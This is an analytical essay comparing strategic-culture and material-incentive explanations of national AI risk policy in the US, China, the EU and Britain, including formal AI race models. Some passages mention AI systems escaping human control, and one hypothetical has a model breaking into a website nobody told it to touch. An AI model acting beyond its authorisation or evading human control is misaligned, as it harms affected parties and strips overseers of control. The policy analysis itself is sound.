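# Culture or Material Incentives: Explaining National Differences in AI Risk Policy

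## The differences to be explained

Governments differ widely in how they handle the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). China requires companies to register a model with the internet regulator and meet the regulator's standards before offering the model to the public. The US federal government asks companies to cooperate but requires very little of them. The European Union (EU) passed one broad statute, then postponed some of the statute's most significant obligations. Britain funds a well-regarded research institute on AI risk but has no general AI statute.

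There are two competing kinds of explanation for these differences. One is based on strategic culture, roughly the beliefs about conflict and rivals that a nation has formed through its history. The other is based on material incentives, meaning what a government or company stands to gain or lose in security, money, market share or political office, regardless of its traditions. Both are meant to explain AI risk policy, which is what a government or developer says, requires, funds and enforces to limit harm from AI. Most of the debate is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

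### What counts as a risk

The term "AI risk" covers several kinds of harm. People can misuse a model, such as to break into computer networks or design a pathogen. A system can fail by accident in ordinary use. It can also act in ways that its operators do not want and cannot stop, which specialists call loss of control. Armed forces can hand decisions about the use of force to machines, and governments or firms can use AI to violate people's rights, such as through surveillance or censorship. These categories overlap a good deal. If a model breaks into a website nobody told it to touch, that is an accident and perhaps also a small loss of control.

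Governments weigh these harms differently, and they do not all mean the same thing by "AI safety". In the United States, Trump and the heads of several large technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, its safeguards cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to technical systems in unintended ways, but not political opinions.

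The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and official usage gives it a broader meaning still. Standards issued in March 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, require developers to guard against 31 main risks, according to Alex Colville of the China Media Project. Violations of "core socialist values", the party-state's official code, head the list, and they include undermining national unity. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it at least monthly. Colville asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, for cultural programmes of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of western China. Two gave a stock reply that named no programme. The third named some and added praise of the government's own work. One question to three models is a small test, but the replies fit the sample questions that accompany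 the standards.

Colville was arguing against a more hopeful view. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, had written that China cares about the same safety risks, and other observers had pointed to a pledge on AI safety that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville found that ten of those companies also contributed to the standards. But the two views conflict less than the dispute suggests. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers have also been preparing for loss of control, and Colville accepts that some of the 31 risks match international ones. The Chinese term for "safety" covers more than the English one, with political control as the first priority. Counting Chinese rules with "safety" in the title will therefore overstate how much China does about catastrophic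 risks, though dismissing them all as censorship will understate it.

### What a policy consists of

A policy can consist of statements, binding rules, money and institutions, and enforcement. An explanation that works for one of these may fail for another, so they are worth considering separately.

On the day of the White House accord, Trump committed the companies' leaders to outside audits and board oversight of their models, and told the audience that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". A theory about American beliefs in rivalry explains the remark more easily than the audits. A deep European attachment to individual rights might explain why the EU legislated at all, but it can hardly explain why the EU later gave companies more time to comply, since nobody supposes that the attachment faded in between. Statements also take little effort, and a government can make them for an audience.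 Enforcement takes officials' time and companies' money, so it is better evidence of what a government wants, though it is also the hardest to observe from outside.

### National positions in December 2026

**United States.** Congress has passed no binding law on the safety of frontier AI. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets up voluntary government testing of the most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The September accord is also voluntary, but at a meeting on December 3 the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The government may have more control than the word "voluntary" suggests. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals before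 Congress and remark that the one with a full licensing regime would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Several states have passed binding laws. Tam's guide for businesses, *United States*, lists California's requirement that large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (in effect since January 2026), a New York law that takes effect in January 2027, and yearly independent audits in Illinois from 2028.

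**China.** Over four years, Chinese regulators have built what *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls the most extensive and detailed AI regulations in the world. The rules require models to be registered and tested. Regulators also enforce some of the rules. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties against the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking those on labelling AI-generated content. According to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* in The Straits Times, the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls in October on 23 AI technologies, including the largest models, and a spokesperson said one aim was to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

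The European Union's AI Act is binding law across the member states. Its transparency duties took effect on August 2, 2026, but a July 2026 amendment moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Mills notes.

**Britain.** The government's AI Security Institute, which has no statutory basis, tests models and studies emerging risks such as loss of control. In April 2026, *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes) reported that ministers had put a major bill for a central AI authority on hold, leaving regulation virtually absent. Britain also joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris AI summit.

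China and the EU have gone further than the United States and Britain in adopting binding national rules. Britain, however, is among the leaders in building institutions that test frontier models for dangerous abilities. A theory that sorts countries into the cautious and the reckless therefore cannot account for both patterns.

### Four theories in place of two

The American political scientist Michael Desch sorted theories of state conduct by whether the cause lies inside the country or in its relations with others, and by whether it is material (resources and payoffs) or ideational (beliefs and norms). Together these distinctions give four kinds of theory, rather than the two that "culture or incentives" suggests.

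| | Material causes | Ideational causes |
|---|---|---|
| **Domestic** | Company revenue, lobbying, votes | National beliefs left by history, strategic culture among them |
| **International** | Relative power, the technology race, access to chips | Norms and policy ideas that countries share or borrow |

One American decision shows how international and domestic material explanations differ. In May 2026 the White House had a draft executive order that gave the government up to 90 days with an advanced model before release. It called off the signing, and the order that Trump signed in June allows up to 30 days. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) gives an international explanation, attributing the delay to Trump's worry that the order would make American companies lose their lead while China was pressing them. CyberScoop's *Trump administration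 releases scaled-back AI executive order* gives a domestic explanation, describing lobbying against the draft by industry and by advisers such as the technology investor David Sacks, who afterwards welcomed the shorter period because developers could comply without delaying their releases.

Neither explanation depends on culture, but they lead to different predictions. If fear of China shortened the review, a longer American lead should make Washington more willing to accept a long review. If lobbying shortened it, the size of the lead hardly matters, and a change of advisers might be enough to lengthen the review. Both explanations could be true, and the companies had a strong incentive to present their own convenience as a national need.

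Domestic incentives can also push the other way. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Two of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare appeared within about a month. The timing is consistent with an explanation based on electoral incentives, but the poll question combined AI with data centers, and a voter who objects to a nearby data center may have no view on frontier models.

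China is the usual example for the domestic, ideational box. The "Century of Humiliation" is the Chinese name for the period from the Opium Wars of the mid-nineteenth century to 1949, when foreign powers repeatedly defeated and exploited the country. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* traces the Chinese public's view of AI to the memory of that period. It argues that when the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, the phrase recalled the opium trade, and that the founders of successful Chinese AI companies became national heroes. This is an explanation of a public mood, and it would need several more steps to explain why a regulator demands 2,000 test questions.

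The international, ideational box holds norms that cross borders. In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that a human must always control nuclear weapons, according to *Китай предлагает ввести экспортные ограничения на ИИ-модели* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT about China's export controls. Two rivals with very different political systems accepted the same principle, as one would expect if ideas about acceptable conduct spread between states. A realist, who explains state conduct mainly by power and security, would reply that neither side gave up anything it wanted, because machines that can launch nuclear weapons without human orders also endanger their owner.

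A single statement can fit more than one category. Trump's line about winning and losing might express a sober judgement of the balance of power with China, an American habit of seeing technology as a contest, or a sales pitch. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and argues that technology companies then promoted the idea of a race in Washington. On that account, commercial interests helped create a belief that now looks like national culture. Material and ideational causes can be hard to separate in China too. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth since 2017 as the country's perception of its own technological and economic position has changed.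 That perception is an idea about material conditions, and it may be wrong.

### Why the answer matters

People who want stronger safeguards in another country need to know whether beliefs or incentives drive its policy. If beliefs do, persuasion may help, as may long-term contact between experts and careful translation of both words and ideas, since two delegations can agree on "AI safety" but mean different things by it. If incentives do, even the best arguments won't move a government that expects to gain from racing. Outsiders would then do better to change the incentives, through liability for harm or access to chips and markets, and to find ways to verify what a rival does, so that restraint no longer seems to give the other side an advantage.

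The grid makes the advice more specific. Verification between Washington and Beijing would help if each government is holding back from regulation because it fears the other. If the obstacle is a domestic lobby that dislikes delays, verification would do little, but an election might help a good deal.

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. Sheehan expects "the cold calculus of national (and political) self-interest" to guide decisions in both capitals, so Sheehan's proposal for the dialogue does not ask either side to trust the other or to sign a binding agreement. Each side would make its own systems safer for its own reasons, while officials exchange testing methods and learn how seriously their counterparts take a given danger. Without such knowledge, Sheehan argues, leaders will assume that the other side has dropped safety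 in order to win. Although Sheehan explains policy by incentives, much of the proposal is meant to change what each side believes about the other.

Sheehan also rejects the bargain that a pure theory of incentives would suggest, in which the United States loosens its chip export controls and China does more about safety in return. Sheehan argues that AI safety is a complex and changing problem, and that a government acting only to win a concession would lack the sustained desire to solve it that progress requires.

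## How strategic culture is supposed to shape policy

In the 1970s, American strategists were working out how a nuclear war might stay limited. Each side would hold back some weapons and spare some targets, and the threat of worse strikes would restrain the enemy even after fighting began. This could work only if both sides understood it the same way. Jack Snyder, writing for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, doubted that they did. In *The Soviet Strategic Culture* (1977), he argued that the doctrine conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs, and that Soviet leaders might therefore ignore American ideas of mutual restraint.

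The models Snyder criticised treated the two superpowers as interchangeable players in the same game. As Longhurst (2004) explains in *Germany and the use of force*, Snyder thought the Soviet Union's experience of war had given its decision-makers a particular way of seeing strategic questions, which they passed on to their successors. He called this a strategic culture and defined it as the "ideas, conditioned emotional responses, and patterns of habitual behaviour" concerning nuclear strategy that members of a national strategic community share and have learned through instruction or imitation.

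The group in this definition is a community of strategists, much smaller than a nation. Its members learn their beliefs from one another, so anyone who uses the concept should be able to say who taught whom. Snyder later told the security scholar Tamir Libel that the aim had been to study the cultures and subcultures of armed forces, other professional elites and political authorities, rather than supposed differences between whole nations (Libel 2020, *Strategic culture as a (discursive) institution*). Many later writers dropped that restriction.

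Snyder attached three caveats. First, the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous. Second, even deep beliefs could change, though slowly, as technology and other conditions changed. Third, doctrine was only one influence on what Soviet leaders would do in a crisis, because the temptations and constraints of the situation might also influence them. Snyder therefore accepted that a culture can be real and still fail to explain a particular decision.

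### Four generations of research

In *Caveat Emptor*, a lecture on the merits and dangers of the concept, Johnston (2023) divides the research since Snyder into four generations. Researchers in all four distrust theories that explain strategy by power and rational calculation alone, but each generation defines strategic culture differently.

The first generation of scholars, in the 1970s and 1980s, used "strategic culture" to mean "modes of thought and action with respect to force", which lead to dominant national beliefs about strategy. Colin Gray, one of the concept's strongest advocates, compared American and Soviet "national styles" in these terms. Gray (1999), in *Strategic culture as context*, still counts preferred methods of operation as part of a culture, although Johnston objects that including conduct in the definition makes the theory impossible to refute.

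In the 1980s a second generation of scholars defined strategic culture as a stock of widely available attitudes to violence that leaders draw on to make force against supposed enemies look legitimate. In this account, culture justifies choices that leaders have made for other reasons. These scholars would ask which policies American talk of an AI race helps to justify, such as lighter rules for developers, and would care less whether the speakers believe it.

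Johnston belongs to the third generation, which began in the 1990s. Johnston defines strategic culture as ideas about the role and usefulness of military force that people take for granted and that make one ranking of strategies seem uniquely realistic. The definition excludes conduct so that researchers can ask whether the ideas explain it. The drawback was a narrow focus on grand strategy, the broadest choices a state makes about security.

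Fourth-generation scholars, writing since the 2000s, define strategic culture as shared beliefs about what armed forces are for, how they should operate, and the collective identity that determines who counts as a threat. They also study smaller states and non-state groups, and they expect cultures to change. Libel argues that earlier scholars could not account for changes in behaviour because they assumed that a nation has one uniform culture that persists over time. The political scientist Alan Bloomfield proposes instead that one strategic culture contains several subcultures, which compete in public debate. Each has its own view of who the country's friends and enemies are, and this view shapes how its adherents interpret material facts such as relative power and technological change.

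There is no settled definition of strategic culture. In *Strategic Culture*, a report on the concept's use in deterrence, Kuznar (2023) includes both beliefs and "patterned behaviors" in the definition, much as Gray does.

### From three questions to a ranking

Johnston's own version is the easiest to follow from belief to decision. It starts with three questions that a strategic community answers, usually without noticing that it has done so:

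- How frequent is conflict in human affairs?
- How far are disputes zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss?
- How effective is violence?

Each of the three answers can range from low to high. Johnston calls a community hyper-militarist if all are high and hyper-pacifist if all are low.

The answers together produce a preference ranking, the order in which an actor prefers its options. Officials who think that war is always likely, that any concession helps the enemy as much as it hurts their own country, and that force usually works should rank attack first, defence second and concessions last. Officials who see war as an aberration, expect most disputes to have a settlement that benefits both sides, and doubt that force works should rank them in the reverse order. Mixed answers produce other rankings. For example, officials who expect constant, zero-sum conflict but doubt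 that force works would probably put defence first, since they see nothing to gain by starting a fight.

A ranking of options is more useful for prediction than a single favourite because governments often cannot have their first choice, and a ranking shows which option to expect next. A ranking based on culture should also stay much the same when circumstances change, whereas one based on a calculation of advantage would not. Johnston, whose best-known study concerns Ming dynasty China, looks for the underlying beliefs in metaphors, in historical analogies such as Munich or Vietnam, and in claims about cause and effect that keep appearing in a country's strategic texts or never appear.

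One country may contain several rankings. In China, Johnston finds a hyper-militarist strand, rooted in Maoism and Leninism, in which conflict is everywhere and zero-sum. Another strand is ordinary power politics, in which states have some shared interests and use both force and institutions to protect their sovereignty. There is also a more liberal strand, in which development benefits everyone and trade and international bodies can keep conflict in check. Johnston therefore advises against naming strategic cultures after countries. It is safer to say that decision-makers in Beijing currently hold a certain type of strategic culture than that Chinese culture is of that type.

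### Where the causal chain can break

The full theory is a causal chain in which a formative experience produces a shared belief, institutions teach it to newcomers, the belief yields a ranking of options, and the ranking guides policy.

West Germany fits this chain unusually well. Longhurst begins with the physical and moral ruin of 1945, which Germans call *Stunde Null*, or zero hour. It left a widespread conviction that the country should keep a low profile in military matters. As West Germany rearmed between 1949 and 1956, its leaders built that conviction into institutions through legal limits on the armed forces, democratic control over them, conscription, and close integration with allied organisations. People who had not lived through the war then learned the lesson from written records and commemorations. The resulting policy was to show restraint and to act with allies rather than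 alone.

The first weak point is the step from experience to belief, because people can draw different lessons from the same history. *Comparative Analysis of U.S. and Chinese Strategic Cultures* traces a defensive Chinese outlook to Confucian values and repeated invasions, and an offensive American outlook to the safety provided by two oceans. One could just as easily argue that a country invaded many times might decide to strike first, and that a safe country might decide it can wait. The article also notes that China has become more assertive under Xi, and that many observers attribute this to China's growing power, which is a material cause.

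The occupying powers set many of the terms of Germany's rearmament, and Longhurst describes the country's new strategic culture as a product of both what outsiders demanded and what Germans offered. Relative power therefore helped create a culture that scholars later used to explain why Germany did not behave as theories of relative power predict.

Teaching may be the weakest part of the chain for AI policy. An officer or diplomat can absorb a strategic culture over a long career in the institutions that preserve it, but many of the people who shape AI policy, such as the adviser and technology investor David Sacks, have had no such career. It is not obvious how beliefs handed down in defence institutions would reach them unless the wider society also holds those beliefs. Longhurst concentrates on political and military elites and treats public opinion mostly as background, which makes it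 harder to study how beliefs might reach policymakers through the wider society.

Shared beliefs can fail to produce a clear ranking of policy options. Longhurst recounts the political scientist John Duffield's analysis of Germany after the Cold War, when it had to decide whether to send troops on missions beyond the defence of allied territory. Germany's aversion to force was a reason to refuse, but its commitment to acting with allies favoured taking part. Both beliefs belonged to the same strategic culture and had reinforced each other during the Cold War.

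Even a clear ranking may not determine policy. Johnston says that factors such as organisations' standard procedures, domestic opposition, leaders' personalities and an adversary's actions can intervene.

Duffield also suggests that culture should matter most when the international situation is complex and uncertain or when a decision involves many people. Frontier AI meets both conditions. Officials do not know what the next generation of models will be able to do, and ministries, armed forces, legislatures and companies all have some say in the rules. This is a decent reason to look for cultural influence on AI policy, though uncertainty also makes it easier for lobbyists to present their interests as facts.

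### How a strategic culture changes

Longhurst divides a strategic culture into three levels that change at different speeds. The deepest level consists of foundational elements, which are basic beliefs about the use of force that date from the culture's formative period and strongly resist change. Security policy standpoints form the middle level and are the accepted views, at a given time, of how best to serve those beliefs. Regulatory practices are at the surface. They are the long-standing policies and routines through which a country applies its basic beliefs, and they change more easily than the foundational elements.

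Most change in strategic culture is what Longhurst calls fine-tuning. When an old policy fits a new situation badly, elites argue over what their core beliefs now require until one interpretation wins. This is how Germany went from disputing whether its forces could legally serve abroad, in the early 1990s, to joining the war in Kosovo in 1999. Fundamental change is rarer and requires a trauma severe enough to discredit the core beliefs, as happened in Germany in 1945. Some practices also outlast the reasons for them. Germany kept conscription after the Cold War while much of Europe was abandoning it, even though its forces had taken on different tasks.

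Libel adds another route, in which one subculture can replace another as the dominant one while the political system stays in place. An election may be enough, and Libel cites Trump's first victory as a clear break with the ideas behind American security commitments since the Cold War.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave scholars a new shock to study. Finabel (2026), a European organisation for cooperation between armies, uses strategic culture to examine why Germany, which had long avoided military force as a tool of foreign policy, changed course so suddenly that it surprised its allies. *Crisis and Change in Strategic Culture* (2025), a conference paper on EU member states, treats such crises as opportunities for change, but finds that earlier research does not explicitly explain how a crisis leads to a new culture.

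A shock is also poor evidence that culture matters more than incentives, because it usually changes both. The invasion may have unsettled German beliefs about force, but it certainly made the threat to Germany's allies more pressing. Longhurst's scheme doesn't solve this problem, because almost any new policy can count as a new interpretation of old beliefs. Longhurst accepts this and regards strategic culture as unfalsifiable.

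Gray sets a stricter standard. He thinks "culture" is too grand a word for anything people can significantly reshape within a year, or even a decade. AI policy can change within weeks, as it did in 2026 when the White House shortened its planned review of new models. By Gray's standard, American strategic culture cannot have changed in that time. A contest between subcultures might explain the shorter review, but so might lobbying or fear of China, and a theory of stable national beliefs gives no way to tell which explanation is right.

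### From armed force to AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Culture*, Theo Farrell and Kenneth Payne, two scholars of war, extend the idea of strategic culture to AI. They expect culture to shape how armed forces develop and use AI at three levels: the organisation, the nation and the international community.

The habits of a particular army or navy also matter. The British army practises "mission command", which means leaving decisions to the most junior commander who can sensibly make them. In Wavell Room's *The British way in AI warfare*, Payne expects habits like this, along with wider British views on ethics, to make British military AI look very different from China's. But the direction of the effect is uncertain. In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, Payne compared handing decisions to a machine with mission command, but noted that a commander can imagine how a human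 subordinate will react and cannot do the same with an AI system. An army used to delegating might therefore adopt autonomous weapons sooner than others, or it might be more aware of what it would lose by replacing human subordinates.

At the national level, Farrell and Payne see early signs that the United States, Russia and China differ. Payne told the Carnegie Council that American AI grew out of government funding, venture capital, universities and start-ups, which he traced to individualism, nonconformity and a belief in the impartial rule of law. His explanation doesn't show how much these beliefs add, because the first half of it is largely about money and institutions.

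At the international level, Farrell and Payne expect groups of states and scientists to develop common ideas about which uses of military AI are acceptable and effective, and these ideas may eventually spread worldwide. Culture would then make countries more alike. This is plausible, but it means the theory can explain both difference and similarity. To make a prediction that could fail, a researcher has to say beforehand which level of culture will dominate a given decision.

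Policy can also shape strategic culture. Payne describes war, culture and technology as acting on one another. In this account, a threat leads a state to invest in a technology, the state's culture affects how it does so, and building the technology changes the culture. Payne acknowledged that no one could establish much in 2021, because it is hard to describe a culture without stereotypes, particularly from outside, much of the relevant work is secret, and many countries had only recently taken up AI.

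All of this concerns military AI. Applying strategic culture to rules for commercial models requires the further assumption that officials see frontier AI as part of a contest between states. Some do, but a regulator who writes labelling rules for AI-generated videos may not be thinking about rival states.

### A worked example

If officials see AI as a contest, Johnston's three questions can be adapted to AI as an illustration, although Johnston was asking about military force.

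The question about the frequency of conflict becomes whether rivalry over advanced AI is constant or avoidable. The question about zero-sum disputes becomes whether one side's gain is always the other's loss, or whether both could lose together, for example if a model escaped human control. The question about violence becomes whether a lead in AI brings security. A government's broad options are then to race for that lead, regulate its own developers, or seek an agreement with its rivals. If each question is answered yes or no, there are eight combinations, and four are enough to show the reasoning.

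| Is rivalry constant? | Is one side's gain the other's loss? | Does a lead bring security? | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Race, regulate, agree |
| Yes | No | Yes | Race, agree on shared dangers, regulate |
| Yes | No | No | Regulate, agree with verification, race |
| No | No | No | Agree, regulate, race |

A government that answers yes to every question will race, because it believes a lead is necessary and useful. It prefers domestic rules to an agreement because it can relax its own rules at will, while an agreement might bind it even as its rival cheats. Its safety measures should mostly protect the lead, for instance by preventing model theft.

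If the same government came to believe that some dangers threaten both sides, it would still race, but it would accept narrow agreements on those dangers. Broad domestic regulation would become its lowest priority, since such rules would slow the country's developers without winning any concessions from the rival.

Now suppose the government also stopped believing that a lead brings security. Racing would cost money and add danger for no benefit. The government would put domestic rules first because they reduce accidents at home whatever the rival does. An agreement would also help, since an accident abroad could do harm at home, but a government that expects constant rivalry would want to verify compliance. A government that answers no to every question has less reason to worry about cheating, and would put an agreement first because domestic rules cover only its own developers.

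Trump's remark about winning super intelligence implies a yes to the second and third questions, which puts it in the first row. The nuclear agreement with Xi fits the second row better, so one leader's words and actions can point to different rankings within the same month. Sheehan's proposal that each side make its own systems safer is close to the third row, but Sheehan argues for it on grounds of self-interest.

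The third question, whether a lead in AI brings security, is the hardest to treat as cultural because the answer depends partly on facts, such as how quickly a rival can copy a new model and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. A government that changes its answer after an intelligence report is estimating gains and losses, as a material theory would expect. For strategic culture to explain the policy, the answers must predate AI and be fairly resistant to evidence. In that case, officials who believe that a lead in AI brings security should belong to a community that believed the same about earlier weapons, and they should keep that belief when a rival catches up.

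## How material incentives are supposed to shape policy

An explanation based on material incentives predicts that officials will reconsider a policy when a rival catches up, because the gains and losses from each option have changed. Realists focus mainly on security, but a minister who delays a law to protect a local employer is also responding to material incentives.

### Five incentives and their predictions

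A country's position in the technology race affects how much it risks by being cautious. A leader with a large lead can run long tests and stay ahead, but if a rival is close behind, the same tests might let the rival overtake it. A leader's rules should therefore loosen as its lead shrinks. A country that is behind also has a reason to take risks, since caution would keep it behind.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every field, or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI it built. Suppose that the winner takes everything, that capability largely decides who wins, and that losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good. If the two states are equally capable, the formulas give two stable outcomes,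 in which either both pause or both race. If one is far enough ahead to win nine times in ten when both are equally careful, the leader pauses and the other races.

A country that is behind might also be content to wait. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that China could let the United States be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can match or outperform people at most tasks), obtain the research through espionage, and then put it to better use. A government with that plan has little reason to cut corners on safety. We therefore can't predict a country's policy from its being second unless we also know what second place is worth to it.

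Governments also care who pays for a rule. A country with no frontier developer of its own risks few jobs and little tax revenue by demanding expensive tests, so we would expect it to write stricter rules than a country that has one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studies places in this position, including the EU. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties in the sample for companies that provide AI models, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. These cases fit the prediction, but the sample as a whole does not. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. The reason is probably also material, since these governments cannot license or tax the companies, which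 can leave a small market if the rules become a nuisance. The incentive should work best in a market too valuable for foreign companies to leave.

Companies that bear such costs tend to suspect protectionism. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), an advocacy paper from an industry-aligned American think tank, calls the rules of American allies discriminatory. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, also expect some governments to use their rules to hinder imports and favour local industry. But a heavier burden on foreign companies does not by itself prove a protectionist motive, because any rule aimed at the most capable models will fall mainly on American and Chinese companies. A better test would be whether a government relaxes the rule when a domestic company grows large enough to be covered by it, as it should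 if it regulated to shift costs abroad.

Dependence on imported chips gives the supplier's government leverage over the buying country. While supply continues, the buyer should avoid AI rules that the supplier strongly dislikes, and subsidise chip production at home in case supply is cut off. Once the supplier restricts sales, as the United States has done to China, the buyer has less to gain from deference and should spend more on self-sufficiency. It might also welcome an international cap on computing power, which would hurt the leading country more than the buyer.

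The revenue at stake should make governments more lenient as the AI industry grows. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites an estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. Companies can offer part of such gains to a country that treats them leniently. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which offered technology companies low taxes and light regulation within the EU. As more companies came, bringing well-paid jobs and exports, Ireland had more reason to accommodate them. Luxembourg and the Netherlands began to match its terms.

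But money can also be a reason for caution. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries should care about the benefit left over after accidents, misuse and disruption, and that a country good at managing these could overtake one that had advanced AI earlier. On this view, a government might regulate out of pure self-interest, whatever its rivals do. The incentive to regulate should be strongest where AI already runs much of the economy, and it should grow after a costly accident.

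Politicians also face incentives at home. The costs of a safety rule fall on a few companies that will spend heavily to stop it, while the benefits are spread thinly over the public. Lobbyists should therefore win most often on technical rules that get little public attention, and voters should matter more when harms are visible and an election is near. Roussel and colleagues accept that a governing party trying to stay in office may act against the country's long-term interests. They also cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The pollster was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, and agreeing with a statement does not mean that someone would change their vote over it.

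With five incentives to choose from, a materialist can nearly always find one that fits a country's policy. They can explain a strict rule by saying that foreigners bore the cost, or a lax one by saying that the industry was valuable. As with strategic culture, researchers therefore have to say beforehand which cause they expect to dominate.

### The race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the first formal statement of the argument about racing. In its model, *n* teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI.

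Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum *μ*. Each team also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

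A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability *μ* determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is small, a team can easily make up for low skill by cutting precautions.

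The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. The result depends on what the teams know.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it, because a win pays *s* on average and a rival's win pays *s*(1 − *e*). But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has now added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

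*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

If each team knows only its own capability, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Less capable teams therefore take more risks.

If everyone knows everything, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, written Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ. This is worth doing only if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), the second team's payoff from letting the leader win, where *e* is the level of enmity. The leader can therefore raise its safety to *s* = Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.3.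 If enmity is half as strong, the safety level rises to 0.6.

With *μ* set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

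Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and so does a technology that rewards skill over risk-taking. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and they seldom win against many competitors.

Surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, since a team that finds a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions. Better intelligence on a rival's progress could therefore make the race more dangerous. This result doesn't apply to the exchange of testing methods that Sheehan proposes for Washington and Beijing, because that exchange concerns safety, and the model doesn't include one team helping another to be safer.

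Enmity (*e*) in this model measures how bad a rival's victory would be on a scale from disaster to one's own success. If a government values winning at 1, losing at 0 and disaster at −9, then losing is nine-tenths of the way up the scale. That makes *e* only 0.1, however much the government dislikes its rival. Enmity therefore depends heavily on how bad officials think a disaster would be.

The model also assumes that making AI safer always slows development, which Jackson would dispute is true over the longer run. In the model, one team always wins, because even a perfectly careful team keeps building and the teams cannot agree to stop.

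### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Many people who doubt that rivals could agree to stop racing describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has a version in which each country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses for safety while the other continues then always loses security. This follows from the formula, which has no term for the danger that both sides lose control.

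Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to build superintelligence is extremely dangerous even for the country that expects to win. They start from two assumptions that advocates of racing also make, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are well-informed, rational actors that care above all about survival. Under these assumptions, rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack before it was finished. A system that could defeat any army would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it, and a race leaves little time to learn how to prevent that. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enough power to overturn their own country's democracy.

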